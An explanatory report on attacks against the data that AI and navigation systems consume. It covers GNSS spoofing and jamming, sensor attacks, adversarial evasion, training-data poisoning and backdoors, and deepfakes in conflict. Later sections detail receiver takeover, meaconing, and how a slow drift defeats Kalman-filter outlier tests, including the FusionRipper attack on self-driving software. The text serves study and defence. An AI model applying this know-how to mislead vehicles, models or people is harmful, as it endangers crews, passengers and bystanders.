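# Corrupting the Data That AI Systems Consume: Satellite-Navigation Spoofing, Sensor Attacks and Deepfakes in Conflict

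## What does it mean to corrupt the data an AI system consumes?

AI systems act on outside data such as radio signals from navigation satellites, camera pictures, radar and laser echoes, satellite images, and posts and videos from the internet. Someone who can falsify that data can change what a system does without altering its software. Armies now use AI to find targets, steer drones and sort intelligence, which gives their opponents a reason to try. Civilian ships, airliners and cars depend on many of the same signals and are vulnerable in the same way. Chinese military writers treat data, alongside algorithms and computing power, as a target of *counter-AI*, meaning measures to defeat an opponent's AI. People also use this data, often moments after software has processed it, so false data may deceive a machine, a person, or a person through a machine.

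### From signal to decision

Ukraine's battlefield software, DELTA, is an unusually well-described example of the path data takes. James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, traces a sighting through it in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. An operator watches some thirty live drone feeds on a dashboard called Vezha, while an AI platform called Avengers inspects the connected video and flags a probable vehicle. A person looks at the flagged picture, classifies the object and publishes it to a shared map with its coordinates, the time, the image and the name of whoever reported it. A commander with authority over that area can then order a strike.

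The drone finds its position with a receiver for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS, the European Galileo and the Russian GLONASS. *Jamming* drowns the satellite signals in noise, so the receiver gets no usable data, and a drone over the front line must then navigate by other means or abort its task. *Navigation spoofing* replaces the signals with counterfeits, from which the receiver computes a false position or time. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes one military use, which is to steer an opposing drone away from the area it is supposed to monitor. The false signals deceive the receiver, and the crew may not notice until the drone's pictures stop making sense.

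Besides the receiver, the drone carries cameras and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation so that the autopilot can track the drone's movement. A *sensor attack* uses a physical signal or object to make a sensor give a false reading. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on drones, ground robots and self-driving cars, describes how light can mislead the downward-facing camera that a low-flying drone uses to judge its drift. Such an attack could push a scout drone off its observation point. From here on, "sensor attack" refers to attacks on cameras, laser scanners, radars and inertial sensors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots, also includes GNSS jamming and spoofing, which is logical because a receiver is a sensor, but this report treats them separately because satellite navigation has its own literature and record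 of incidents.

A camera can also work perfectly and still send a misleading picture, because the object in front of it is fake. A *decoy*, such as a dummy howitzer at the edge of a wood, is an object or emitter built so that an enemy will mistake it for a real target. It can deceive both the model and the operator.

The autopilot next combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of the drone's position and motion, weighting each sensor by how far the designers trust it. Engineers call this *sensor fusion*, and many attacks fail at this stage. Zhang and colleagues argue that a sensor error matters only if it survives fusion and the software after it. In their account, GNSS spoofing produces a wrong position estimate only if GNSS dominates the fusion. If the inertial sensors register steady flight while the receiver shows a sudden jump of a kilometre, a well-designed filter will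 give the receiver less weight, but a poorly designed one will follow the false position. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes a case in which counterfeit signals give a surveillance drone a falsely high altitude. The autopilot descends to correct the apparent error, and without a defence the drone eventually lands.

Later stages of processing can enlarge an error as well as remove it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a car with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance by timing reflected pulses, detects a phantom vehicle at middle distance. The phantom is harmless until the car's prediction software extends the phantom's track into the car's own path, which makes the planner brake hard.

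If a reconnaissance drone calculates a target's coordinates from its own position, navigation spoofing can attach the wrong location to a genuine image. A person reviewing the image would see a real howitzer, correctly labelled, but could not tell from the image that the coordinates were wrong.

The video then reaches the model. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the system detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. Andreasen, also citing the ministry, makes the narrower and more believable claim that it detects 70% of the vehicles and equipment visible in processed video, at about 2.2 seconds per item. The ministry's announcement doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which one would want in order to judge how the system copes with decoys.

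*Evasion* means shaping an input so that a trained model misreads it. *Hacking AI*, Lohn's (2020) primer for policymakers, demonstrates this with a photograph of a Georgetown University building. A common image classifier labelled the building a castle with 85.8% confidence. After changes that a person would struggle to notice, it labelled the building a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. In Lohn's military example, an army recovers a crashed spy drone and uses its model to design camouflage against similar drones. The camouflage only has to fool the model, so a soldier watching the same video might still see a truck. Such camouflage is much harder to achieve than the demonstration suggests, because Lohn edited a stored file, whereas a pattern on a vehicle has to work as distance and viewing angle change. Zhang and colleagues rate this as difficult, though researchers have done it.

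The operator sees a picture with coloured frames on it. The Star's *How software is reshaping war* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, describes green frames for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange where friend and foe were hard to tell apart. Most of the evidence behind a colour is hidden, although DELTA keeps the image and the reporter's name for anyone who opens the record. False data can enter at this stage without involving a sensor. Andreasen wants units to train with compromised accounts, duplicate reports and stale tracks as well as decoys. A stale track, which is out-of-date information, may look the same on the map as one that an enemy planted.

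The last target is the person who decides. In Andreasen's account, reviewers classify an object only as specifically as the evidence allows, perhaps as "car" or "howitzer", perhaps as unknown. Commanders and analysts also use material their own drones did not collect, including video from the internet. This material can include *deepfakes*, meaning AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or imagery that someone presents as a genuine record. A military example would be a fabricated recording of a general ordering a retreat. Deepfakes are aimed at people, but software that gathers and sorts online media will take them in too.

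### Blinding and misdirecting

Jamming stops usable data from reaching a system, while navigation spoofing supplies false data that the system accepts. The distinction applies well beyond navigation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks on a system's *availability*, which deny users timely and reliable access to it, from attacks on its *integrity*, which make it produce the outputs an adversary wants.

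False data can be harder to notice than missing data. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published the bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* in July 2026, as interference was growing around conflict zones, including the Gulf. According to the bulletin, crews usually notice jamming at once because systems stop receiving GNSS signals. Spoofing may take longer to detect, so EASA considers it the greater safety risk. A missing position sets off warnings and prompts the crew to use a backup, but a false position has the same format as a true one, so it reaches every system that uses it, including the map display, clock, fuel calculation and terrain warning system. EASA describes spurious "pull up" alerts during cruise, some of which led crews to climb rapidly without coordinating with air traffic control. In those cases, the receiver accepted a false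 position, the warning system calculated correctly from it, and the pilots responded to the alarm as they were trained to do.

Spoofing tends to be harder to notice than jamming, but EASA's text shows exceptions. Crude spoofing can be obvious, for instance when the map suddenly places an aircraft in another country. No cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing, and some of their side effects are similar. Some aircraft still show a misleading position, or cannot use GNSS at all, after they have left the affected area.

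Camouflage that hides a vehicle from a model is better counted as misdirection than as blinding, even though the operator gets no alert in either case. The video and software are still running, and the output amounts to a report that nothing is there. An operator watching thirty feeds will probably rely on that report.

### Training data and live inputs

All the attacks described so far happen while the system is in use, but *data poisoning* happens earlier, when an attacker plants false examples in the data from which a model learns. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks by stage, placing poisoning in training and evasion in deployment. Shaza Arif, writing in December 2025 for The Forge, a website of the Australian Department of Defence, gives a hypothetical naval case in which poisoned data makes a sonar model worse at telling friendly ships from hostile ones.

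Poisoning works because a model learns whatever patterns its training data contains, including unwanted ones. It does not always require a break-in. Lohn describes an attacker who first distributes a harmless program that resembles malware they plan to release later. An antivirus model may learn from the harmless program that similar code is safe, and then let the malware through. An army could in principle do the same by letting an opponent's sensors record a misleading pattern of activity for months before the deception is needed.

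An evasive pattern affects only the inputs that contain it and leaves the model unchanged, but a poisoned model and all its copies stay faulty until someone finds the bad examples and retrains the model. A *backdoor* attack combines the two methods. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the deployed model to trigger the error. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as the only attack in the literature that needs control of both training data and live inputs.

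Live inputs often become training data. Ukraine's ministry says that its training set holds 5 million labelled battlefield frames, mostly from DELTA, and is continually growing. The system trained on them processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, and the ministry now lets defence companies train their own models on the same frames. If a decoy deceives a human reviewer and the footage enters the set labelled "air defence system", the error could affect several companies' models. This is an inference from how the data flows, not a reported event, and careful labelling would catch some such errors.

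Lohn points out that freezing a model, so that it no longer updates, stops further poisoning but also gives attackers a fixed target for evasion.

### Two meanings of "location spoofing"

Writers use "location spoofing" both for a false position and for a false picture of a place. ASIS International's *Faking Location Data Is Easy and Can Have Serious Consequences* covers both without separating them. It begins with Pokémon Go players who faked their whereabouts to catch rare creatures, and says GPS data is unencrypted and easy to replace with a false signal, which is true of the open civilian signals. It then discusses fake satellite images, which the geographer Bo Zhao's research group also calls "location spoofing". The University of Washington's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021) gives two examples of fake satellite images that look genuine, one of a fire in New York's Central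 Park and one of India covered in coloured lights on the night of Diwali. Binghamton University, where one of Zhao's co-authors works, also mixes the two meanings by mentioning fabricated GPS signals in its account of the same study.

Navigation spoofing and falsified satellite images have little in common technically. In this report, *navigation spoofing* means transmitting counterfeit GNSS signals, which make a receiver calculate the wrong position. A *falsified satellite image* is an overhead picture that someone generated, edited or mislabelled to show what was not there. It misleads an analyst, or an image-reading model, about what exists at a place whose coordinates may be correct, and no check on radio signals will expose it. Neither term covers a ship that broadcasts false data about itself over AIS, the Automatic Identification System that ships use to report their identity and position.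 The ship's own receiver may be working normally, and the false data misleads everyone else.

### Old tricks, new readers

Most of these methods are older than AI. Militaries have long jammed radio and built dummy equipment to deceive people. In *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, Corn, a former US Cyber Command lawyer, gives the example of the "Rupert" dummies that the Allies dropped by parachute across Normandy on D-Day to draw German troops away from the beaches. He sees a newer element in *machine-to-machine deception*, where generative AI produces radar, heat or sound signatures for an enemy's machines to consume.

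When software processes the data first, a falsification no longer has to look right to a human, as Lohn's triceratops shows. Software also filters what people see. Nobody can watch 100,000 video streams a month, so if the model misses a vehicle, a person who would have recognised it may never see it. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistake, whereas one sentry might be fooled and another not, and an attacker with a captured copy can look for that mistake in advance.

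There is also less time to catch the mistake. NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*, relaying a New York Times report of August 2026, says DELTA has drastically cut the time needed to plan and carry out a drone strike. Arif considers a human in the loop one of the main protections against corrupted data, but concedes that adding one back risks losing the speed the army bought the system for.

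Software makes some old tricks harder. DELTA can link sightings from several crews and findings from electronic-warfare teams to the same object, so a dummy howitzer has to look real from more than one angle and perhaps in more than one part of the spectrum.

The law lags behind both developments. If false data sends a strike to a place where civilians are, Corn finds it difficult to hold the deceiver responsible unless the deceiver took control of the weapon. He warns that stretching "control" to cover corrupted data would arguably relieve the side that fired of its own duty to take precautions.

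## How does a false satellite-navigation signal move a receiver?

A GNSS receiver computes its position from the arrival times of radio signals. Spoofing falsifies those times, so the mathematics of an ordinary position fix explains most of what a counterfeit signal can do, including side effects such as dozens of ships appearing at the same spot.

### Four satellites, four unknowns

Each satellite carries an atomic clock and transmits its own repeating code, along with a message that gives its orbit and the time of transmission. The receiver generates a copy of the code and shifts it in time until it matches the incoming one. The match shows when the signal arrived. The receiver subtracts the time of transmission to get a travel time of around 70 milliseconds, then multiplies that by the speed of light to get a distance to the satellite.

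With a perfect clock, a receiver could find its three coordinates from three such distances. Receivers have cheap quartz clocks, though, and a clock that is wrong by one millisecond makes every distance wrong by 300 km. Engineers call the measured distance a *pseudorange* for this reason. Penn State's *The Pseudorange Equation*, part of a university course on GPS, writes it as follows:

p = ρ + dp + c(dt − dT) + dion + dtrop + εmp + εp

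| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | the pseudorange, which is the distance the receiver measures |
| ρ | the true distance between satellite and receiver |
| dp | error in the satellite's stated orbit |
| c | the speed of light |
| dt | the satellite clock's offset from GPS time (positive if the clock is slow) |
| dT | the receiver clock's offset from GPS time (positive if the clock is slow) |
| dion | delay in the ionosphere, expressed as a distance |
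| dtrop | delay in the lower atmosphere, expressed as a distance |
| εmp | multipath, the error from signals that bounce off something on the way |
| εp | noise in the receiver |

The satellite's message supplies its position (X, Y, Z) and approximate corrections for its clock and the ionosphere. The other errors are usually small. That leaves the receiver's coordinates (x, y, z), which appear in the true distance, ρ = √[(X − x)² + (Y − y)² + (Z − z)²], and the receiver's clock error, dT. Each satellite contributes one equation, so a receiver needs at least four satellites to solve for the four unknowns. According to Penn State's *The Navigation Solution*, the receiver can recalculate its clock error with every fix, which is one reason a quartz clock is good enough.

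These equations do not depend on where the signals really came from, so the receiver uses a false pseudorange in the same way as a true one.

### What one microsecond does

Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond. Suppose a receiver has one satellite directly overhead and three others 30 degrees above the horizon, spaced evenly around the compass.

If all four signals arrive a microsecond late, all four pseudoranges grow by 300 metres. No movement of the receiver could produce that result, because a move in any direction changes some of the distances more than others. The only solution that fits is the old position with a new clock error, so the receiver's computed time falls one microsecond behind the true time. A diagram in *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues, 2022) shows that an equal delay on every satellite's signal leaves the position unchanged,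 while a delay on just one moves it.

Now suppose that only the overhead signal is late, so its pseudorange grows by 300 metres and the other three stay the same. The receiver then calculates a position 600 metres too low and a clock error of one microsecond. At that lower position, it would be 600 metres farther from the overhead satellite and 300 metres farther from each of the low ones. The clock error takes 300 metres off every range, leaving the overhead range 300 metres longer and the others unchanged, which matches what the receiver measured.

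Delaying the signal from one of the low satellites instead moves the computed position about 230 metres sideways, directly away from that satellite, and 200 metres up, and shifts the clock by two-thirds of a microsecond. The size and direction of the error depend on where the satellites are in the sky.

Most receivers can pick up signals from more than four satellites, so a single false range is easy to catch because it conflicts with the others. To produce a believable position, an attacker has to change all the ranges so that they fit the same false location. Moving a receiver 30 km, far enough to put a ship at an inland airport, requires shifting each signal's arrival time by only about a tenth of a millisecond at most.

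### Faint signals, published codes

The satellites are about 20,000 km away. According to Penn State's *The Legacy Signals and Power Spectral Density Diagrams*, the main civilian GPS signal leaves the satellite with an effective power of 479 watts and reaches the ground with about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. Almost all of the loss occurs because the signal spreads out as it travels, weakening with the square of the distance. In the presentation *GNSS compared to terrestrial signals*, the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs likens reception to trying to see a light bulb from 23,000 km away, and calculates that the signal from a mobile phone one kilometre away is over a million times stronger.

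Satellite signals are weaker than the background noise when they reach a receiver, which can pick them out only because it has a copy of the code to compare them with. This works very well when nobody interferes, but it leaves almost no margin against a transmitter on the ground. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter 20 km away, a thousand times closer than the satellites, can match their strength with a millionth of the power.

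A strong signal alone would only jam the receiver. To spoof it, the attacker also needs the right codes, which are public for civilian signals. The official GPS specification, *NAVSTAR GPS Space Segment/Navigation User Segment Interfaces* (Anthony, 2022), is approved for unlimited public release, so any manufacturer can build a receiver and anyone can build an imitation satellite signal. Bhatti and Humphreys add in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that the message the satellites send along with the code is highly predictable, so an attacker can prepare a convincing copy of it too. Military GPS signals use encrypted codes, which nobody can generate without the secret key.

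### Capturing a receiver

A receiver already following the true signals has *lock* on them, meaning it keeps adjusting its own copy of each code to stay aligned with the incoming one. To make the receiver accept false signals, an attacker has to break this lock or take it over.

The crude attack makes the receiver lose its lock on the true signals. The attacker jams them, or transmits counterfeits that are badly out of step with them, which has much the same effect. The receiver then searches for the satellites again, and will probably lock on to the counterfeits if they are much stronger than the real signals. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) still lists jamming before spoofing as a standard method.

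This approach leaves traces. The receiver may lose its position for a while, and when the position returns, the time has usually jumped. In the 2008 conference paper *Assessing the Spoofing Threat*, Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues judged that crude attacks were the greatest near-term threat because they were easy to carry out. They also judged that a receiver could easily detect such attacks if its maker had added even basic checks, which most makers had not done.

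*GNSS Spoofing and Detection*, by Psiaki and Humphreys, describes a gradual takeover in which the receiver never loses its lock. At the target's antenna, each counterfeit signal first lines up with the real one, so the receiver cannot tell them apart and the position it calculates does not change. Once the counterfeit is stronger, the receiver tracks it instead, and the attacker can slowly shift its timing. The false ranges all change together and remain consistent with a single position, so comparing satellites with one another does not reveal the attack, and the display shows no gap or jump.

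It is also much harder to do, because the attacker must know the position and motion of the target's antenna precisely enough to match the real signals at that point. GPS World, a trade magazine, published a report from Humphreys's laboratory at the University of Texas that no civilian receiver tested there had withstood a gradual takeover. But those tests took place over cables or inside shielded enclosures, where the attacker did not have to follow a moving vehicle from a distance. They are strong evidence that receivers of the time were vulnerable, but weaker evidence of how often such an attack would succeed in the field.

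Attackers can also rebroadcast real signals, a technique called *meaconing*. The attacker receives satellite signals in one place and retransmits them to a receiver elsewhere, strongly enough to override the originals. The target then computes the position of the antenna that picked up the signals. Liu and Papadimitratos call this the easiest way to produce a spoofing signal, because the attacker does not have to imitate anything. For the same reason, meaconing can work on encrypted military signals, even though Psiaki and Humphreys consider them safe from the gradual takeover when the receiver is properly secured.

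A rebroadcast signal always arrives late because it has taken a detour. The part of the delay common to all the satellites' signals makes the receiver's clock read slow, by the same arithmetic as in the last example. Psiaki and Humphreys describe a receiver that computes 8:59:59.999 when the time is really 9:00:00.000. *Self-Supervised Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with Opportunistic Data* (2025) points out that a receiver with an accurate clock and a recent position could notice the sudden shift. The paper also describes a refined attack that delays each satellite's signal separately, which can give the receiver a false position other than the recording antenna's without also making its time wrong.

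### Why ships appear in clusters

The false signals for all the satellites normally come from a single antenna, as Todd Humphreys, the Texas engineer behind much of this research, explains in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*. If one ship is 3 km from the antenna and another is 6 km away, the signals take 10 microseconds to reach the first and 20 microseconds to reach the second. On each ship, the delay is the same for every imitated satellite because all the signals travel the same path. A delay common to all the signals affects only the receiver's clock, so both receivers compute the same false position, and their clocks differ by 10 microseconds.

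Every receiver that the transmitter captures computes the same false position. Ships broadcast their computed positions over AIS, so all the ships in an anchorage can appear at one point on a tracking map. If the attacker moves the false position, the captured ships appear to move together. Some ships appear to trace circles, although neither the ship nor the transmitter is circling. Humphreys suspects that this is the default pattern of certain cheap spoofing devices.

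Ships often carry a second GNSS receiver in case the first fails, but this geometry also makes the backup ineffective against spoofing. Bhatti and Humphreys warn that spoofing affects both receivers alike. The two will agree, and a crew could easily take that as confirmation that the false position is correct.

Moving a group of ships to a false location while keeping them the right distance apart is far more difficult. It takes several antennas, and each additional ship further limits where they can be placed. For five or more ships in formation, there is at most one workable antenna position for each imitated satellite. Clusters are probably so common in the records because the simplest arrangement produces them, and an attacker who only wants to keep drones or missiles away has little reason to use a more complex one.

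*Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (Clements, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *broadcast* spoofing, which affects every receiver in a wide area, from *targeted* spoofing, in which the attacker follows one vehicle and tailors the signals to it. Targeted spoofing is the rarest kind because it is so demanding. The recent ship and aircraft cases look like broadcast spoofing, and the civilians affected were probably not the intended targets. Their receivers typically show a sudden jump in position or time, which basic checks would catch, but many older receivers lack them.

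Clements and colleagues also found a way to use the split between position and clock to locate a transmitter on the ground. A receiver moving relative to the transmitter picks up the false signals at a slightly shifted frequency, just as a siren changes pitch when it passes. The movement shifts all the signals equally, so the receiver's software treats this shift as drift in its own clock. If the receiver is on a satellite in low orbit, its computed position will be false, but its clock drift shows how fast it was approaching or leaving the transmitter at each moment. The researchers can calculate the transmitter's location from those changing speeds.

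A test of the method with Spire Global, a satellite company, used a cooperative transmitter at a ground station whose location was known, on a frequency outside the navigation bands. A spoofer could reduce the method's accuracy by making the false clock drift erratic, but that would also make the spoofing trivially easy for victims to detect.

### False time

Many receivers stay in one place and are used only to get the time. Phone networks use GNSS to synchronize their base stations, power grid operators use it to time-stamp measurements at distant points, and automated trading systems use it to time-stamp transactions. Psiaki and Humphreys list all three as possible targets. Humphreys recalls that Logan Scott, a GNSS researcher, warned about phone networks and power grids when few people took spoofing seriously. These warnings are based on how the equipment works, and neither text reports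 an actual attack on such a system.

How much a false time matters depends on the user. Grid operators compare the phase of the alternating current at different places, and on a 60-hertz grid one cycle lasts about 16.7 milliseconds. A clock error of one microsecond, equivalent to 300 metres of range, would shift the measured phase by only about 0.02 degrees. An error of one millisecond would shift it by about 22 degrees, making the grid's condition look quite different from what it is. The small clock errors that come with most position spoofing would therefore do little harm to grid monitoring, but an attacker who deliberately falsified the time might do considerable harm.

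A false signal can also make a receiver's time wrong while its position stays right. GPS time omits leap seconds, the occasional one-second adjustments to civil time, so the satellites transmit the current difference between the two and receivers apply it. A false value would set a ship's clock wrong by whole seconds. Bhatti and Humphreys calculate how this would affect a navigator who used the stars as a backup. Because the Earth rotates, a five-second clock error would shift the computed longitude by 0.02 degrees, or about 2 km at the equator. They consider this comparable to the other errors of celestial navigation, so it would probably not endanger a good navigator.

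False time nearly always deceives a machine rather than a person, because hardly anyone checks the time-stamp on a power-grid measurement. With a false position, a captain may look out of the window and see that the map is wrong.

### From the laboratory to the Kremlin

A 2001 report for the US Department of Transportation warned about civilian GPS spoofing and criticized the lack of published research on what a spoofer made from commercial parts could do. Security managers who tracked valuable cargo by GPS often assumed that the system was secure. Warner and Johnston (2002) tried to correct this belief in *A Simple Demonstration that the Global Positioning System (GPS) is Vulnerable*. Both worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

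In 2008, Humphreys and four colleagues built a more capable device, which Scientific American describes as the first publicly acknowledged civilian GPS spoofer. It combined a receiver with a transmitter, so it could carry out the gradual takeover. They thought they had to build one to learn which parts of an attack were hard, and therefore which defences were worth having. They also asked four makers of high-quality receivers about spoofing. All four knew of the weakness, but none had taken even basic steps against it. The makers doubted that the threat was serious and said that any countermeasures should not be too expensive. By Humphreys's account, military officials also thought the problem was manageable.

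Demonstrations on real vehicles followed. In June 2012 the Texas team transmitted false signals with official permission at White Sands, New Mexico, and captured the receiver of a hovering drone. *UT researchers hack yacht’s GPS system* (2013), in the university's student newspaper, The Daily Texan, reports that the team fooled the autopilot into diving towards the ground. An autopilot holding a fixed height would dive if false signals indicated that the drone was climbing. The drone's small size probably mattered too, since Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, find that most small drones still rely on GPS alone for navigation.

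Andrew Schofield, captain of the 65-metre yacht *White Rose of Drachs*, invited the team aboard after hearing Humphreys speak. The experiment took place in June 2013, about 30 miles off the Italian coast, according to UT News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea*. From the upper deck, two graduate students pointed a briefcase-sized device at the ship's GPS antennas, and its signals slowly overpowered the real ones.

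Bhatti and Humphreys designed the false drift to look like the effect of an ocean current. When the display showed the yacht sliding sideways, the captain steered back towards the planned line. His corrections were taking the real yacht out of a corridor extending 200 metres to either side of its route, while the display showed it safely inside. The team later increased the rate of drift, and by the end of that stage the position error had reached about 700 metres.

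The test shows that false signals can steer a large ship, but the conditions favored the spoofer. The captain knew about the experiment, and the spoofer was on board, where the team could measure the true signals and knew exactly where the target antennas were. A hostile operator on the shore or on another vessel would have neither advantage. Bhatti and Humphreys cite the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* as evidence that an unsuspecting crew might not notice a false position. The ship ran aground near Nantucket in 1995 after a GPS antenna cable came loose, with no spoofing involved. The system went on estimating the position from compass and speed alone until the error reached 31 km. The crew misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another, because the GPS had always been right before.

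After Iran captured a secret CIA drone in December 2011, an Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had spoofed it into landing in the wrong country. Psiaki and Humphreys report this claim and rumours of spoofing in Korea, but when they wrote, they knew of no confirmed malicious attack of the gradual kind.

Humphreys dates the first spoofing observed outside an experiment to 2016, when Russia began operating spoofers around places that Vladimir Putin was visiting. The Moscow Times' *Russia Tricks GPS Signals to Hide Putin's Location, Report Says* (2019) describes drivers passing the Kremlin whose navigation software suddenly placed them several miles away. The American research group C4ADS (2019) produced the fullest early survey, using public data to identify 9,883 suspected instances at ten locations in Russia, Crimea and Syria. These affected the navigation systems of 1,311 civilian ships.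 The Moscow Times reported them as 9,883 "spoofing operations" by Russia, which overstates the finding. An instance in such data is a suspected effect on a receiver, and one transmitter left running could produce many.

Axios' *How Russia tampers with GPS* (2019) adds that the false signals often gave the coordinates of airports. Humphreys thinks the purpose was probably to protect Putin from assassination by drone, and the choice of airports would fit that. Small drones use GPS for geofencing, software limits that keep them out of forbidden areas, and airports are an obvious place to restrict. A drone with such a limit would compute that it was over a runway and stop.

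Spoofing also affected taxis. Axios, citing C4ADS, reports that the Russian internet company Yandex had to redesign its ride-hailing app because it billed passengers for sudden trips to the airport whenever a driver passed through a spoofed area.

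## Can a vehicle notice that its position is false?

Software with a simple speed limit would detect a false position that makes a taxi appear to jump from the Kremlin to an airport in a second, but it would miss one that drifts away from the true position at walking pace. The slower attack is harder for nearly every defence to detect. A vehicle can check the strength and direction of satellite signals, compare the signals with one another, with its other sensors or with a map, or verify them with a cryptographic key, but each check detects only attacks that fail to fake the specific property it tests.

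### Checks inside the receiver

The simplest check is to measure signal strength. A spoofer's signal usually has to be stronger than the satellites' signals, so even a receiver with one antenna can check for a sudden rise. Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, point out that reflections between tall buildings also make signal strength fluctuate, which causes many false alarms. The check can also miss a counterfeit signal that is closely aligned with the real one.

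A signal's direction is harder to fake. Genuine signals arrive from satellites all over the sky, while an ordinary spoofer sends all of its signals from one antenna. A receiver with several antennas can compare the phase of each signal at each antenna and work out which direction it came from. An attacker would need several transmitters in believable places to pass this check.

The main obstacle is that few cars or small drones carry such an array. US export law used to add to the problem by listing *controlled reception pattern antennas*, arrays that can reduce reception from the direction of a jammer, as military goods. Hansen and Skalski (2026) say in *DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise*, a US Department of Transportation briefing, that removing the antennas from that list has opened a faster route to civil use.

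Receivers can also use *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM), which measures the ranges to more than the four satellites needed to calculate a position and tests how well they all fit a single position. RAIM works well against one faulty satellite but fails when a spoofer's false ranges all fit the same false position, as any competent spoofer's will.

### How sensor fusion weighs a position

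Inertial sensors offer a more independent check because they do not depend on radio signals, but their small errors build up. An accelerometer that reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high will put a vehicle's estimated position off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. GNSS errors fluctuate but do not build up like this, so designers combine GNSS with inertial sensors.

Most do so with a *Kalman filter*. The filter predicts the vehicle's position from its last estimate and the inertial readings, then corrects the prediction whenever a position arrives from GNSS or another source. Along one axis, the correction is:

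new estimate = x + K(z − x), where K = P / (P + R)

Here x is the predicted position, z is the measured position, and P and R are their respective variances, which measure uncertainty. The weight K lies between 0 and 1. The measurement moves the estimate a long way when the prediction is uncertain (large P) and has little effect when the sensor reports high uncertainty (large R).

The filter usually tests a measurement before using it to correct the position estimate. It computes (z − x)² / (P + R) and discards the measurement if the result exceeds 3.841, which ordinary noise alone would cause only 5% of the time.

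For simplicity, suppose GNSS is a car's only source of position, and P and R stay constant at 1 and 3 square metres. K is then a quarter, and the test rejects any GNSS reading more than 3.92 metres from the prediction. The table compares a sudden sideways jump of 30 metres with a drift that starts at 3 metres and grows by 0.75 metres with each reading.

| False reading | Shift in the reading | Distance from the prediction | Test value | Result | Error in the estimate |
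|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single jump | 30 m | 30 m | 225 | rejected | 0 m |
| Drift, 1st reading | 3 m | 3 m | 2.25 | accepted | 0.75 m |
| Drift, 2nd reading | 3.75 m | 3 m | 2.25 | accepted | 1.5 m |
| Drift, 40th reading | 32.25 m | 3 m | 2.25 | accepted | 30 m |

The test misses the drift because it measures each reading's distance from the filter's estimate, which the earlier accepted readings have already shifted. At one reading per second, the car is 30 metres out after 40 seconds, with no alarm.

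If the vehicle also has a laser scanner that matches its surroundings to a map, and this supplies a true position with a weight of three-quarters after every GNSS reading, the error stays below about 1.3 metres however long the attack lasts. Each false reading can push the estimate by at most 0.98 metres, a quarter of the rejection limit, and each laser position then removes three-quarters of the accumulated error.

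This result depends on the filter continuing to give weight to the laser's position measurements. If rain or an outdated map makes those measurements less certain, they correct the filter's estimate less, and its error grows. Once the estimate is far enough from the true position, the rejection test discards the laser's correct measurements as outliers, and the filter relies on GNSS alone.

### FusionRipper

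*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) showed this failure in Baidu Apollo, the software behind a Chinese self-driving taxi service. Apollo's filter combined GPS, inertial sensors and laser map-matching, and its published position error was only 5.4 cm. Many engineers had expected this kind of sensor fusion to defeat GPS spoofing in practice.

The team searched exhaustively for the most damaging run of ten false GPS readings at each point in a recorded drive. In 76% of cases, even the worst run could not shift the fused position estimate by the 0.9 metres needed to take a car off a local road. On artificial data without sensor noise, the shift never exceeded 7.6 cm. But in 14% of the cases from the real drive, it passed 2 metres and grew exponentially, because the fusion filter had begun to reject the laser readings. The researchers called this the *take-over effect* and traced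 it to moments when the filter and the laser system both had relatively high uncertainty.

An attacker cannot see those moments from outside, so FusionRipper, the attack that Shen and colleagues designed, has two stages. The attacker first follows the victim in another vehicle, adds a small, constant offset to its GPS position and watches how it moves. A well-built self-driving car rarely wanders in its lane, so if the victim does, its filter is probably giving GPS too much weight. The attacker then increases the offset rapidly. The victim's controller steers to correct the apparent error, which moves the car in the opposite direction to the offset.

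Given two minutes per attempt, FusionRipper pushed the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3% on each of the six recorded drives. For those figures, the researchers tried many attack settings and picked the best for each drive. When they chose settings in advance, the success rates averaged 84.2% and 80.7%, respectively. On the Apollo recording, neither stage of the attack alone succeeded more than 14.1% of the time, and random false positions pushed the car off the road in 3.7% of attempts.

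Shen and colleagues obtained these numbers by inserting false positions into recorded sensor data, without transmitting a false signal or driving a car off a road. This method assumes that the attacker has already captured the receiver and can track the victim accurately from behind. Neither adding errors to the spoofed positions nor, in a separate test, letting the simulated car react changed the success rates by more than 4%. The study is good evidence of a flaw in the filter, but weaker evidence that someone could exploit it in traffic. The attack deceives only software, so a passenger looking out of the window would see the edge of the road approaching.

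### Cameras, maps and accumulated evidence

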